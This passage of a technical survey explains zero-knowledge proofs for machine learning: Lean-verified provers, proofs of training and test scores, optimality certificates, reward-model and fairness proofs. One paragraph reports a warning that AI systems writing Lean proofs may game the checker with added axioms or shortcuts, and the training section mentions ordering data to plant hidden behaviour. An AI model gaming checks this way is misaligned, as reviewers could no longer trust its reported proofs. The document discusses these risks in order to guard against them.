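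Anthropic's team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not all describe the same system. People have to compare them by reading, and the release includes an interactive tool to help. No part of the prover is formally verified. A bug in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could reveal the weights, for example if the prover reused random numbers that should hide them.

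Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes the formal verification of VEIL, Succinct's tool for adding zero knowledge. The design relied on about 30 pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal's team used Anthropic's Claude models to write the theorems and proofs in Lean, and found that one protocol the paper had claimed was *perfectly* zero-knowledge was only *statistically* zero-knowledge. Perfect zero knowledge means that someone without the secret could produce records with exactly the same probabilities as real ones, while statistical zero knowledge allows the probabilities to differ by a negligible amount. Dalal notes that the error makes no difference in practice, because real systems then apply Fiat-Shamir.

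The proofs were easier to get right than the statements. Lean rejects a faulty proof, but it doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Claude repeatedly put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. It also defined cheating provers that didn't keep all the information a real one would have by that stage. A soundness theorem about these weaker provers could be true and still leave users unprotected against real ones. For a full protocol, reviewers may have to read a thousand lines of definitions and statements. Dalal recommends that people write these by hand and use the AI only for the proofs.

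Reviewers also have to look for *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. A false axiom could let someone prove anything, including that a broken verifier is sound. The Ethereum Foundation counted four explicit axioms in its review of the Lean proofs for SP1, a virtual machine from Succinct. One assumes that a particular feature of the processor model is off. Song reports 696 checked declarations that use only Lean's standard axioms and have no gaps, but lists zero knowledge for the newest version of the prover as an open problem.

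Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run tests before trusting AI-written Lean code, because AI systems may look for ways to satisfy the checker without proving the intended theorem. Dalal's team never caught Claude adding axioms or taking other shortcuts.

Lean's own proof checker has had bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) refers to two August 2026 reports on such bugs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and one command runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that its checking rules are consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. Anyone who relies on FlashProve's Lean proofs could recheck them this way.

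The gap between the Lean verifier and the fast one may also become easier to close. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proving that a verifier never accepts a false claim is harder, but de Moura describes a similar project. A developer used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. Song's fast verifier is also in Rust, so the same approach might work for it. FlashProve's C++ verifier would need a different tool or a rewrite.

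## Linking the proved model to its training and its test results

A proof of inference shows only that an answer came from the committed weights. The provider could have trained those weights on a million purchases, copied them from a competitor or picked them at random, and the proof would still pass. Further proofs about the same commitment can show how the provider obtained the weights, which Peng and colleagues call verifiable training, or how well the weights perform on a test, which they call verifiable testing.

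Suppose one proof shows that the weights in commitment C scored 90% on a test, and another shows that the same weights produced today's answer. The user then knows that a model with that score produced the answer. If the provider replaces its commitment, as a provider using FlashProve eventually must, it also has to prove that the new commitment holds the same weights. Without that proof, the user can't tell whether the old test result applies to the new answers.

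### Proving one training step

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Suppose that B's row in the toy recommender was (2, −1) just before the last step, and that the last training example is a rating of 8 from the user (2, 1). One step of gradient descent, the usual training method, has three parts:

1. The forward pass computes B's score, 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3, which is 5 too low.
2. The backward pass multiplies this error by the user's numbers to find how far to push each weight. This gives 5·2 = 10 and 5·1 = 5.
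3. The update multiplies these by a small number called the learning rate, here 1/5, and adds the results, 2 and 1, to the row. B's weights become (4, 0).

These training steps use only addition, multiplication and division with a remainder, so the methods for proving inference work here too. For each step, the provider commits to the weights before and after it and proves that training on the committed example turns the first set into the second. The provider links the steps by starting each one from the weights committed at the end of the previous one. The last commitment is the C used in every later proof of inference.

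The provider also has to fix everything else that affects the result:

- the training data
- the starting weights, or the seed that generates them
- the algorithm, including the learning rate
- the order of the examples

ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, commits to each training example separately and uses public random numbers to set the order in which they are used. A provider that chose the order itself could give the model hidden behavior on particular inputs without changing the data. Without a public source of randomness, a hash of the committed data can set the order. This is probably weaker, because the provider picks the random strings inside the commitments and could keep changing them until it got an order it wanted.

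Training needs more precise numbers than inference because each change to a weight is small. With a scale of 16, adding 0.01 to a weight would add 0.16 to its integer, which rounds to zero, so the model would not learn. ZKAudit therefore uses scales of up to 32,768. Each doubling of the scale nearly doubles the proving time, because the lookup tables grow with it. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving a training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds at 32,768. In tests on three image datasets, training this way lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points compared with ordinary floating point.

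### Proving a whole training run

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as orders of magnitude more complex than inference, and notes that training runs for a long time, carries state from step to step and often involves randomness. An early system, zkPoT (2023), handled only simple models such as logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves each training step with a protocol similar to GKR and merges the proofs by recursion. The final proof stays the same size however many steps the run has. Kaizen's first reported test used VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and 16 images per step. Each step took 22 minutes to prove, and the finished proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check. Peng and colleagues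 give a later figure of 882 seconds per step. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

VeriML and zkMLaaS, two systems that Peng and colleagues review, avoid most of this work by proving only steps that the client picks at random. But a provider can cheat with a single false step, by swapping in entirely different weights at that step and training honestly before and after it. A client that checks 100 of 10,000 steps would catch this only 1% of the time.

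For language models, the most advanced proofs cover fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that modify their effect. LoRA might train only 65,536 numbers for a weight matrix with 16.8 million entries, but the prover still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the whole model. According to Peng and colleagues, proving takes up to 600 seconds per example for models of up to 13 billion parameters, so 1,000 examples could take a week. The proof doesn't cover the original model's training.

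Even a complete proof of training can't show that the data were submitted honestly. If B's manufacturer submitted the rating of 8 under a false name, the training step above is still valid. The ZKAudit paper lists such poisoned data as one of the system's two main limitations, along with the need to make the architecture public.

### Proving a test score

Customers usually care more about how well a model performs than about how the provider trained it, and a test is much cheaper to prove than a training run. The provider publishes a score k out of n and proves:

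there exist weights W such that Com(W) = C and f(A, W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for exactly k of the n test cases

Here xᵢ is the input in a test case and yᵢ is the right answer. For the toy recommender, the test could be four customers whose purchases are known:

| Customer | Item bought | Full model's choice | Choice using the first weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | B | B | B |
| (1, 2) | D | D | B |
| (3, 1) | B | B | B |
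| (1, 1) | C | D | B |

The full model gets three of the four right and the simplified model gets two, so their scores on the test differ. However, an average score doesn't show that any one recommendation is right.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built with the tool ezkl. The provider makes a separate proof for each test case, and each proof contains the same hash of the weights. If the provider publishes all the proofs, anyone can count the right answers, but competitors could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead publish a further proof that checks the individual proofs and reveals only the total. This protects the answers but can hide serious faults. For example, a face recognition system might have a high overall score and still do much worse on some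 groups of people than on others.

In 2024, these proofs were practical only for small models. For a network with 19,800 parameters that reads handwritten digits, proofs took 3.1 seconds per image, so a test set of 10,000 images would have taken 8.6 hours. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, they took 46 minutes per token. Test results are much faster to prove for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple comparisons, because many cases pass through the same comparisons and the prover can check each comparison once. Peng and colleagues report proving one tree's accuracy on 5,000 cases in 250 seconds.

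Newer systems make such tests affordable for large language models. FlashProve's default check covers only one token of the answer, which is all a multiple-choice question needs, so the earlier budget of about $6.50 for 1,000 requests would pay for a 1,000-question test.

### Why the test has to come after the commitment

A provider that knew the four test customers in advance could change C's weights from (2, 2) to (2, 3). For customer (1, 1), C would then tie with D at 5 and win because ties go to the earlier letter. The other three recommendations would stay the same. The provider could then truthfully prove a score of 100%, even if the new weights made recommendations worse for everyone else.

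An auditor can prevent this by choosing the test only after the provider has committed to its weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed an audit for language models around this order:

1. The auditor announces what it will measure and which results it will accept.
2. The provider fixes the circuit and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the provider.
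4. The provider proves its model's *loss* on those texts without revealing the weights.

The loss is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. Liang, Guo and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. The auditor can also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or look for an unusually low loss on one text, which suggests that the model saw that text during training.

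"PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the proof doesn't cover the training itself, so a provider that had copied a competitor's model could pass. It also means the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 512-token text, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

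These proving times are sums of separate measurements for each kind of operation, made with artificial data, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. A 512-token text is less than a page, so an auditor would need many such texts to get a reliable average.

Committing to a model before the audit doesn't stop a provider from submitting 20 versions and advertising only the one that scored best. The auditor can prevent this by publishing every result, including those of audits that the provider abandoned. The auditor also needs new texts for each version, because the provider can train the next version on the old ones.

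South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep its test questions secret and publish only a hash of them. The hash would show that two models faced the same questions. But the provider has to see the questions to prove its model's answers, so they would stay secret only until the first test. To avoid this, someone else would have to run the model, for example inside a trusted execution environment.

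### Auditing hidden models and data

Once a provider has committed to its data and weights, it can prove other facts about them. In ZKAudit, an auditor sends a function of the data and weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof. The ZKAudit team tested this on a small recommender for MovieLens, a public collection of movie ratings, using 900,188 ratings from 6,040 users, and on a set of 1,020 flower photographs.

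| Audit | Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | How high does the model rank this movie? | Movie ratings | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | How high does the model rank this movie? | Movie ratings | $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | What would the model recommend if its training had been different? | Movie ratings | $8,456 |
| Copyright | Does any training image resemble this one? | Flower photographs | $108 |
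| Demographic | Which groups do the training examples represent? | Flower photographs | $108 |

The censorship audit compares the movie's score with the scores of a random sample of items. It used 600 samples for the first estimate and 14,979 for the second, for 90% confidence in each. But MovieLens has only 3,706 movies, so scoring each one once for a given user would give the exact rank for about $2.60. Like the spot check that Kang and colleagues proposed for Twitter, this audit shows how the model ranks an item, but not whether the service removed the item afterwards.

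The counterfactual audit takes far more computation because the provider has to train the model twice and prove both runs. It could help with the earlier problem of a manufacturer that paid for a high weight. If the manufacturer did this by buying fake ratings, and the auditor knew which ratings were fake, the provider could retrain the model without them and prove whether B still won.

The team estimated, without generating every proof, that proving a training run would cost about half a cent per rating. At that rate, proving one run on a billion ratings would cost about $4.7 million, even for this small model.

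The copyright audit covers only the images in the committed data. The team fine-tuned an existing image classifier on the flower photographs, so the original classifier's training data could still have included a copyrighted picture.

### Advertised size and measured performance

Providers often advertise a model by its number of parameters. Gong, Liu and Li reported in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (July 2026) that a valid proof for a declared architecture does not show that the model is effectively as large as declared. A customer therefore shouldn't pay more for a "400-billion-parameter model" just because its answers come with valid proofs.

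The customer should instead ask how the committed weights scored on a test that an auditor chose after the commitment, and compare that score with cheaper models' scores on the same test.

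## Proving an optimizer's answer optimal instead of proving the run

A test score is only an average, but when a recommendation is a plan from an *optimizer*, a program that looks for the best plan within stated limits, the provider can sometimes prove that no better plan exists. It can make two different claims:

- Solver S, run on data D, returned the plan x.
- The plan x is optimal for data D.

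The second claim doesn't depend on how the provider found x, so the provider may use a secret program, a trained model or a lucky guess. It also often takes less computation to prove, because checking a plan takes less work than finding one. Similarly, the provider did fixed-point division outside the proof, which checked only the quotient and remainder.

Proving that the answer is optimal is also usually more useful to the customer than proving the run. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) cites numerous reports of solvers that returned plans that violated the constraints or wrongly called a plan optimal. A proof that a faulty solver ran as written would still be valid, even if its answer was wrong.

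### A plan and the prices that prove it

Suppose a service tells a bakery how many batches of bread (x) and cakes (y) to make. Bread earns 3 per batch and cakes earn 2. The service has to

maximize 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4 (oven slots), x + 3y ≤ 6 (hours of labor), x ≤ 3 (flour for bread) and x, y ≥ 0

This is a *linear program*, a problem whose goal and limits are all weighted sums. The service recommends (3, 1), which earns 11.

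No plan can earn more than 11. Doubling the oven limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the flour limit, x ≤ 3, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is what the bakery earns.

The multipliers (2, 0, 1) are *dual prices*, one for each limit. An oven slot is worth 2, an hour of labor 0 and the flour for a batch of bread 1. Prices are valid if none is negative and each batch uses resources worth at least what it earns. A batch of bread uses one unit of each resource, worth 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and a batch of cakes uses one oven slot and three hours of labor, worth 2 + 3·0 = 2. So no plan can earn more than the bakery's whole stock is worth, 4·2 + 6·0 + 3·1 = 11. Whenever a linear program has an optimal plan, some set of valid prices gives a bound equal to that plan's value.

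The full check takes 7 multiplications, 8 additions, 10 comparisons and one test that the two totals are equal. For n quantities and m limits, it takes at most 2mn + m + n multiplications and 2(m + n) comparisons. In a proof, each comparison becomes a range check. If the provider recommended (4, 0), which would earn 12, the flour left over would be −1, or 96 modulo 97, so the proof would fail.

A user who has the data can do this arithmetic without any cryptography if the provider sends the prices with the plan. A succinct proof helps when the data must stay secret or the problem is too large for the user to check.

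Neither kind of check can detect an incorrect limit. If the bakery has flour for only two batches of bread, but someone entered x ≤ 3, the proof for (3, 1) still verifies, but the bakery can't carry out the plan. With the correct limit, the best plan is (2, 4/3), which earns 8⅔.

### Otti

*Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) introduced Otti, a compiler that turns such checks into succinct proofs. A developer writes the problem in a subset of the C programming language. Otti works out the conditions on the prices and translates the whole check into equations for the Spartan proof system. An ordinary solver finds the plan and the prices outside the proof.

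Proving the solver's run would take far more equations. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, improves a plan step by step until no further improvement is possible. A circuit can't repeat a step an unknown number of times, so it must include as many steps as any input might need, along with checks on every read from memory. An earlier compiler needed over a million multiplication gates for a problem with three variables and three equations.

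Otti's largest linear program, scsd8, has 2,750 variables and 398 equations, and took less than six seconds to solve and prove. On average, across 28 standard test problems, solving and proving took 40 times as long as solving alone. The proofs were under 100 KB and took less than a second to check. Angel and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified the checks that Otti generates, so a bug could let a worse plan pass.

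They suggest that a school could commit to secret admissions criteria and prove that its admissions were optimal under them. That proof would probably take longer than the ones in these tests, which seem to have put the problem's coefficients directly into the equations, where multiplying by them adds almost no work. With secret criteria, the coefficients would be hidden, and multiplying two hidden numbers can take hundreds of equations.

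Otti also handles *semidefinite programs*, in which the unknown is a symmetric matrix. One use is filling in missing pixels in a picture. The matrix has to be positive semidefinite, meaning that a certain sum built from it is never negative. For the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 5), the sum is 4a² + 4ab + 5b², for any numbers a and b. Nobody can test every a and b, so the prover supplies a second matrix, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), that rewrites the sum as

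(2a + b)² + (2b)²

Squares are never negative, so the condition holds. The prices in a semidefinite program don't always match the value of the best plan. Otti therefore requires both the problem and its price version to have solutions strictly inside their limits, which guarantees a match. On average, solving with a proof took 30 times as long as solving alone, but the largest matrix tested was only 16 by 16.

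### Faster proofs for linear programs

Many of Otti's equations come from comparisons, because a range check needs one equation for each binary digit. *Spain*, by DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, replaces each range check with the single equation t² = s, where s is the limit minus the value being checked. If the value exceeds the limit, s is negative and has no real square root, so the prover can't supply t. Computers can only approximate most square roots, so the equation only has to hold within a small tolerance.

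This wouldn't work by itself in a finite field, because −1 can have a square root there. For example, 22² = 484 ≡ 96 ≡ −1 (mod 97). Spain therefore makes the prover commit to t as an ordinary fraction before the verifier picks the prime at random.

DeStefano and colleagues ran both systems on scsd8, using a single processor thread:

| | Otti | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 3.42 million | 5,900 |
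| Time to prove | 9.9 s | 0.32 s |
| Time to check | 8.9 s | 0.03 s |
| Proof size | 81 KB | 13 KB |
| Zero-knowledge | Yes | No |
| Works without interaction | Yes | No |

Checking Spain's proof for scsd8 took a tenth of the 0.3 seconds needed to solve the problem on the same machine. But a user who has the data could check the prices directly. Even if all 398 × 2,750 coefficients were nonzero, this would take about 2.2 million multiplications, or a few milliseconds on a laptop. Spain's speed will matter more for linear programs if someone makes it zero-knowledge, which DeStefano and colleagues list as future work. For now, a provider with secret data needs a system like Otti.

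Several parties can solve an optimization problem jointly without revealing their data to each other. *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (2022) does this for air traffic management and uses the dual solution to prove the result optimal. Proving took less time than optimizing, probably because computing on hidden data is slow.

### Training as an optimization problem

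Training searches for the weights with the lowest loss, so a provider can also try to prove that its final weights are optimal. Otti does this by checking that no training example would change them. The check takes one pass over the data, while training may take thousands. On average, training with a proof took 80 times as long as training alone.

Angel and colleagues tested this only on classifiers that compute one weighted sum, using data that such a sum can separate perfectly. For the largest dataset, with 6,598 examples, they checked only a random half because of memory limits. The proof took 18 seconds, but if the weights failed on just one example, the check would miss that failure half the time.

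Many different models can pass Otti's check. Suppose a classifier must give at least 1 to buyers and at most −1 to everyone else, and the training data are a buyer (2, 1) and a non-buyer (1, 2). The weights (1, −1) give 1 and −1, and the weights (3, −5) give 1 and −7, so both pass. For a new customer (3, 2), the first model gives 1 and the second gives −1, so the provider can get whichever answer it prefers by choosing between the models.

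A provider that proves the training run still has a similar choice if it picks the random seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained the same kind of model with 1,000 different seeds. In one of five datasets, the seeds could reverse 13.5% of the predictions that a reference model had made with at least 55% confidence.

Their alternative adds a penalty for large weights, which leaves exactly one best model. The provider then proves that its own model is close to that one, using

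distance from the best model ≤ size of the gradient / λ

where the gradient measures how steeply the loss changes at the provider's weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Nobody has to know the best model. For example, take a model with one weight w and the loss (w − 3)² + w², where the second term is a penalty with λ = 2. The gradient is 4w − 6. A provider with w = 1.6 has a gradient of 0.4, which proves that its weight is within 0.2 of the best one. The best weight is 1.5, so the true distance is 0.1.

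Tan and colleagues drew 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the best one, and none reversed a confident prediction. Proving that a model was this close to the best one took 13 minutes for a dataset of about 30,000 examples and nearly five hours for one of 246,000. These times did not depend on how long training had lasted. The bound requires a loss with a single lowest point, which large language models don't have.

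### Problems without a short certificate

The bakery's best plan with flour for two batches of bread included 4/3 batches of cakes. If it can make only whole batches, its best plan is (2, 1), which earns 8. The prices prove only that no plan earns more than 8⅔, but every whole-batch plan earns a whole number, so none can earn more than 8.

Rounding is rarely enough for larger problems. The prover then has to split the problem into cases, such as y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2, and prove a bound for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and there may be no short certificate. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a certificate format for these problems. A VIPR certificate is a list of statements that a checker verifies one by one, using a few rules of inference.

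According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), VIPR also covers looser bounds. A provider that can't prove a plan optimal can therefore prove a limit on how far it is from optimal. Without the rounding step, the bakery would still know that (2, 1) earns at least 92% of the maximum.

Such a bound also makes trained models safer to use as optimizers. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* notes that these models can come within 1% of the optimum on average but do far worse on some inputs. Its hybrid solver uses dual prices to bound the error of each answer, and users set the largest error they will accept.

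The provider can also prove that no plan meets a request. If the bakery in the original problem asks for a plan that earns at least 12, the prices (2, 0, 1) show that this request contradicts the limits. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) proves such contradictions while hiding part of the system of limits.

Some optimizers use rules of thumb that find good plans but give no bound on how far those plans are from optimal, and much of a language model's advice has no stated objective. In these cases, the provider may be able to prove only that the stated optimizer or model produced the answer.

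### Ties between optimal plans

Suppose bread earned 1 per batch and cakes earned 3, with the original limits. The plans (3, 1) and (0, 2) would both earn 6, and the prices (0, 1, 0) would prove either one optimal. A provider paid by a flour mill could always recommend the plan with more bread and attach a valid proof.

A proof of the run would prevent this if the provider had committed to a solver that always breaks ties the same way. The claim could also include a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the plan with the least bread. The provider would then prove that no other plan earning 6 has less bread.

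Another solution is to change the earnings slightly so that only one plan is optimal. If bread earned 0.99, (3, 1) would earn 5.97 and (0, 2) would still earn 6. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019), by Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, uses a change of this kind in a proof system for linear programs, so that the prover can convince the verifier of only one answer. The provider must not choose the change, because it could then pick which of the tied plans becomes optimal.

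More than one set of prices can also prove the same optimum. In the original problem, (0, 2/3, 7/3) and (2, 0, 1) both prove that the maximum is 11. A provider that also sells oven time could show the bakery (2, 0, 1) and suggest that another oven slot is worth 2. The slot would actually be worth nothing, because the flour and labor limits would still hold the bakery to (3, 1).

### Rules that require a particular procedure

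A housing office that must allocate apartments by lottery has to prove that it ran the lottery correctly, with a seed it couldn't control. It can't instead choose the allocation that benefits tenants most. Similarly, proving that the highest bidder won an auction doesn't show that the auctioneer charged the price the rules require.

School admissions can have several *stable* outcomes, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Suppose student 1 prefers school A and student 2 prefers school B, while A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1. Giving both students their first choice is stable, and so is giving both schools theirs. If the law requires the procedure that favors students, a proof of stability isn't enough.

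A provider can prove a required procedure step by step and still use a certificate for any optimization inside it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME, a method a bank might use to explain why its model rejected a loan. LIME runs the model on many random variations of the application, then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The largest weights show which facts mattered most.

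The bank and the customer choose the seed together, so the bank can't keep drawing variations until the explanation looks harmless. The proof shows that the bank generated the variations from this seed and used its committed model. It uses a dual solution to check that the fit is optimal, instead of repeating the fitting. In tests on small neural networks, standard LIME proofs took at most 1.5 minutes to make and 0.12 seconds to check, and were no larger than 13 KB.

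## What the proof says about the quality of a recommendation

Most recommendations have no certificate of optimality. The provider can prove only that its model chose a particular item, and the user still has to decide whether to buy it.

Suppose the toy recommender's four items are tents. The user (2, 1) has good reason to buy tent B if five things are true:

| What has to be true | How tent B could fail | What would reveal the failure |
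|---|---|---|
| The model chose it | The provider has too many B tents and sends B to a user for whom the model chose D | A proof of inference |
| The model does well on cases like this one | Nearly all the test customers camped in summer, but this user camps in snow | Test results for winter campers |
| The inputs are true and complete | The user shares an account with a brother. On their own the user would be (1, 2), and D would win | A look at the profile |
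| The objective is what the user wants | The weights predict which tent people buy, but the user wants one that lasts, and many buyers return B | Figures on returns |
| The advice still holds when the user acts on it | The manufacturer recalls B the next morning | A check on the day of purchase |

A proof of inference would catch the provider with too many B tents. In the other four cases the provider has run its model honestly and the proof passes, but B is still the wrong tent. *zkML Inference Proof*, by AI x Crypto Systems, compares such a proof to a receipt. A shop's receipt is evidence of who sold the tent, but not of the tent's quality.

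### What provenance adds to accuracy

Suppose the named model is right 90% of the time and a cheaper substitute 60%. Without a proof, there is a 20% chance that an answer came from the substitute, so the expected accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

A valid proof raises the accuracy from 84% to 90%. The gain of 6 percentage points is the chance of substitution (0.2) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the named model and the substitute (0.3). The proof cannot raise accuracy further, because it rules out only the substitute's answers, not the named model's mistakes.

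The 90% also applies only to answers that come with a proof. If the provider kept substituting, it would have no valid proof for 20 of every 100 requests. A user who ignored those answers would get 72 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 20 blanks, instead of 84 right and 16 wrong. Ignoring them makes sense if a wrong answer does real harm, but not if any tent is better than none.

A FlashProve proof costs about two-thirds of a cent by the earlier estimate, so the gain covers the cost if a right answer is worth at least 11 cents more than a wrong one. If the chance of substitution were 1% instead of 20%, the difference would have to be about $2.20. A proof would still be worth its cost for a tent recommendation, but probably not for the next song in a playlist.

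### When the better answer has no proof

The substitute might be better than the named model. If it were a newer version that is right 95% of the time, the expected accuracy without a proof would be 91%, compared with 90% for a user who insisted on a proof from the named model.

Human corrections cause the same problem. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and an expert who reviews them corrects five of the ten mistakes but makes one right answer wrong. Now 94 answers are right, but a user who accepts only answers with a proof would reject the six that the expert changed, including the five corrections.

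The provider can avoid this by sending both answers. If the model chose B and an employee who knows about the snow prefers D, the user could receive B with its proof and D with the employee's signature. The user then knows where each recommendation came from and can ask the employee why they prefer D.

### Why the proof carries no reasons

A user who receives "B" with a zero-knowledge proof knows where the answer came from but not why B won. The definition of zero knowledge rules out any explanation because it requires that a program called a *simulator*, given only the public claim, can produce proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. If real proofs revealed that B won because of its first weight, the simulator's proofs would have to reveal that too, without access to the weights. Nobody can use the simulator to cheat, because it relies on something a real prover doesn't have, such as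 the secret point from a KZG setup.

The hidden reason may be what the user needs. B's weights are (4, 0), so its winning score comes entirely from the user's first number. A user who saw this might realize that the first number reflects their brother's taste.

Giving up zero knowledge wouldn't do much to explain a recommendation. A camper couldn't understand it from the coefficients of the toy example's sum-check polynomial, 82, 27 and 63, or from the billions of weights in a large model. The provider can instead include an explanation in the public output and prove how it computed that too, as ExpProof does for loan decisions. But if a language model writes its own explanation, a proof of inference shows only that the model wrote it, so the explanation could still be false.

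### Proving a score from a second model

Another model can provide evidence of quality by judging the answer. A *reward model* scores answers, and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use these scores to train language models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a score came from the stated reward model.

In the VRMaaS example, workers submit answers written with language models, one company scores the answers, and another pays the workers according to the scores. The company that pays needs to know that each score came from the agreed model and belongs to the right answer. VRMaaS therefore ties each proof to the request, the committed weights, the number format and the version of the verifier.

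Liao and colleagues tested reward models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Generating a complete proof took 50 to 206 seconds in the four settings they timed, and auditors could check one in 2 to 5 seconds. The integer version ranked two answers in the same order as the original in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons.

They also tested, on two small models, an ordinary inference proof whose claim left out details such as the request and the model commitment. It still passed after each of six kinds of substitution, including attaching an old proof to a new request, while VRMaaS rejected all six.

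However, the VRMaaS proof doesn't cover the conversion of the text into lists of numbers. If the scoring company does the conversion itself, it could score a better answer and present the result as the score of the worker's answer.

Liao and colleagues state that VRMaaS doesn't show that the reward model is fair, unbiased or hard to game. Proving its score therefore moves the question of quality from the recommender to the reward model. Suppose the recommender is right 90% of the time, and the reward model gives a high score to 95% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. A high score for tent B then raises the chance that B is right to

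(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94

But if both models learned from the same paid reviews, the reward model might give high scores to 95% of the wrong recommendations too. A high score would then leave the chance that the recommendation is right at 90%, and the proof of that score would be just as valid. The user also needs to know how the reward model did on a test, which requires a separate proof.

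### Proving that a model is fair

Providers can also prove that a model meets a precise definition of fairness. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses *local individual fairness*, which concerns people similar to one customer. The certificate gives a distance, and the model makes the same decision for people of any gender, race or other protected characteristic whose remaining details are within that distance of the customer's.

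For example, suppose the toy recommender adds 2 to D's score for women. For the preferences (2, 1), B scores 8, while D scores 5 for a man and 7 for a woman, so both get B. For men, the nearest point where D ties with B is about (1.71, 1.37), 0.47 away from (2, 1). For women, the nearest tie is only 0.16 away. FairProof would report the smaller distance, because gender doesn't change the recommendation for anyone within it. If the recommender added 4, a woman with the preferences (2, 1) would get D and a man would get B, so the distance would be zero.

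To keep the proof manageable, FairProof certifies a lower bound on the distance rather than the exact value. On a German dataset of loan applications, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 KB long. The networks had only two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each, and Yadav and colleagues warn that the method may be impractical for very large models.

A better fairness certificate doesn't mean a better recommendation. If B's manufacturer paid to have B's first weight raised from 4 to 9, the certified distance would grow from 0.16 to about 1.07. More people near (2, 1) would get B regardless of gender, whether or not it suited them.

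Other definitions compare whole groups. *Statistical parity* measures the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions, such as loan approvals. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on this gap without running the model on anyone. It uses the model's weights and summary statistics about the groups, which could come from a census. The toy recommender shows why this is possible. B's score is four times the user's first number, so if two groups' averages for that number differ by 0.5, their average scores for B differ by exactly 2. Neural networks aren't this simple, so FairZK works out how much each layer could enlarge the difference, which gives a looser limit.

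This makes the proof much faster. FairZK took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which proves the model's decisions on thousands of inputs, would take 343,000 seconds for a network with 62,000 parameters. The limit applies only to people who match the statistics, so a bank whose customers differ from the general population couldn't rely on census figures.

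The provider's choice of definition can also decide whether the model looks fair. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay. A bank that approved exactly those 100 people would have a 20-point gap under statistical parity but none under *equal opportunity*, which compares approval rates among people who would repay. A bank that approved everyone would have no gap under either definition, but would lend to 100 people who wouldn't repay.

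### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) try to prove that an individual answer is right. In their example, a student named Bob asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he can't tell from that score whether 42 is right.

A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then has to prove to a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is a fixed program that people write for one kind of question, and they prove mathematically that it will almost certainly reject a wrong answer from any model.

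The team tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model proves it by supplying the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

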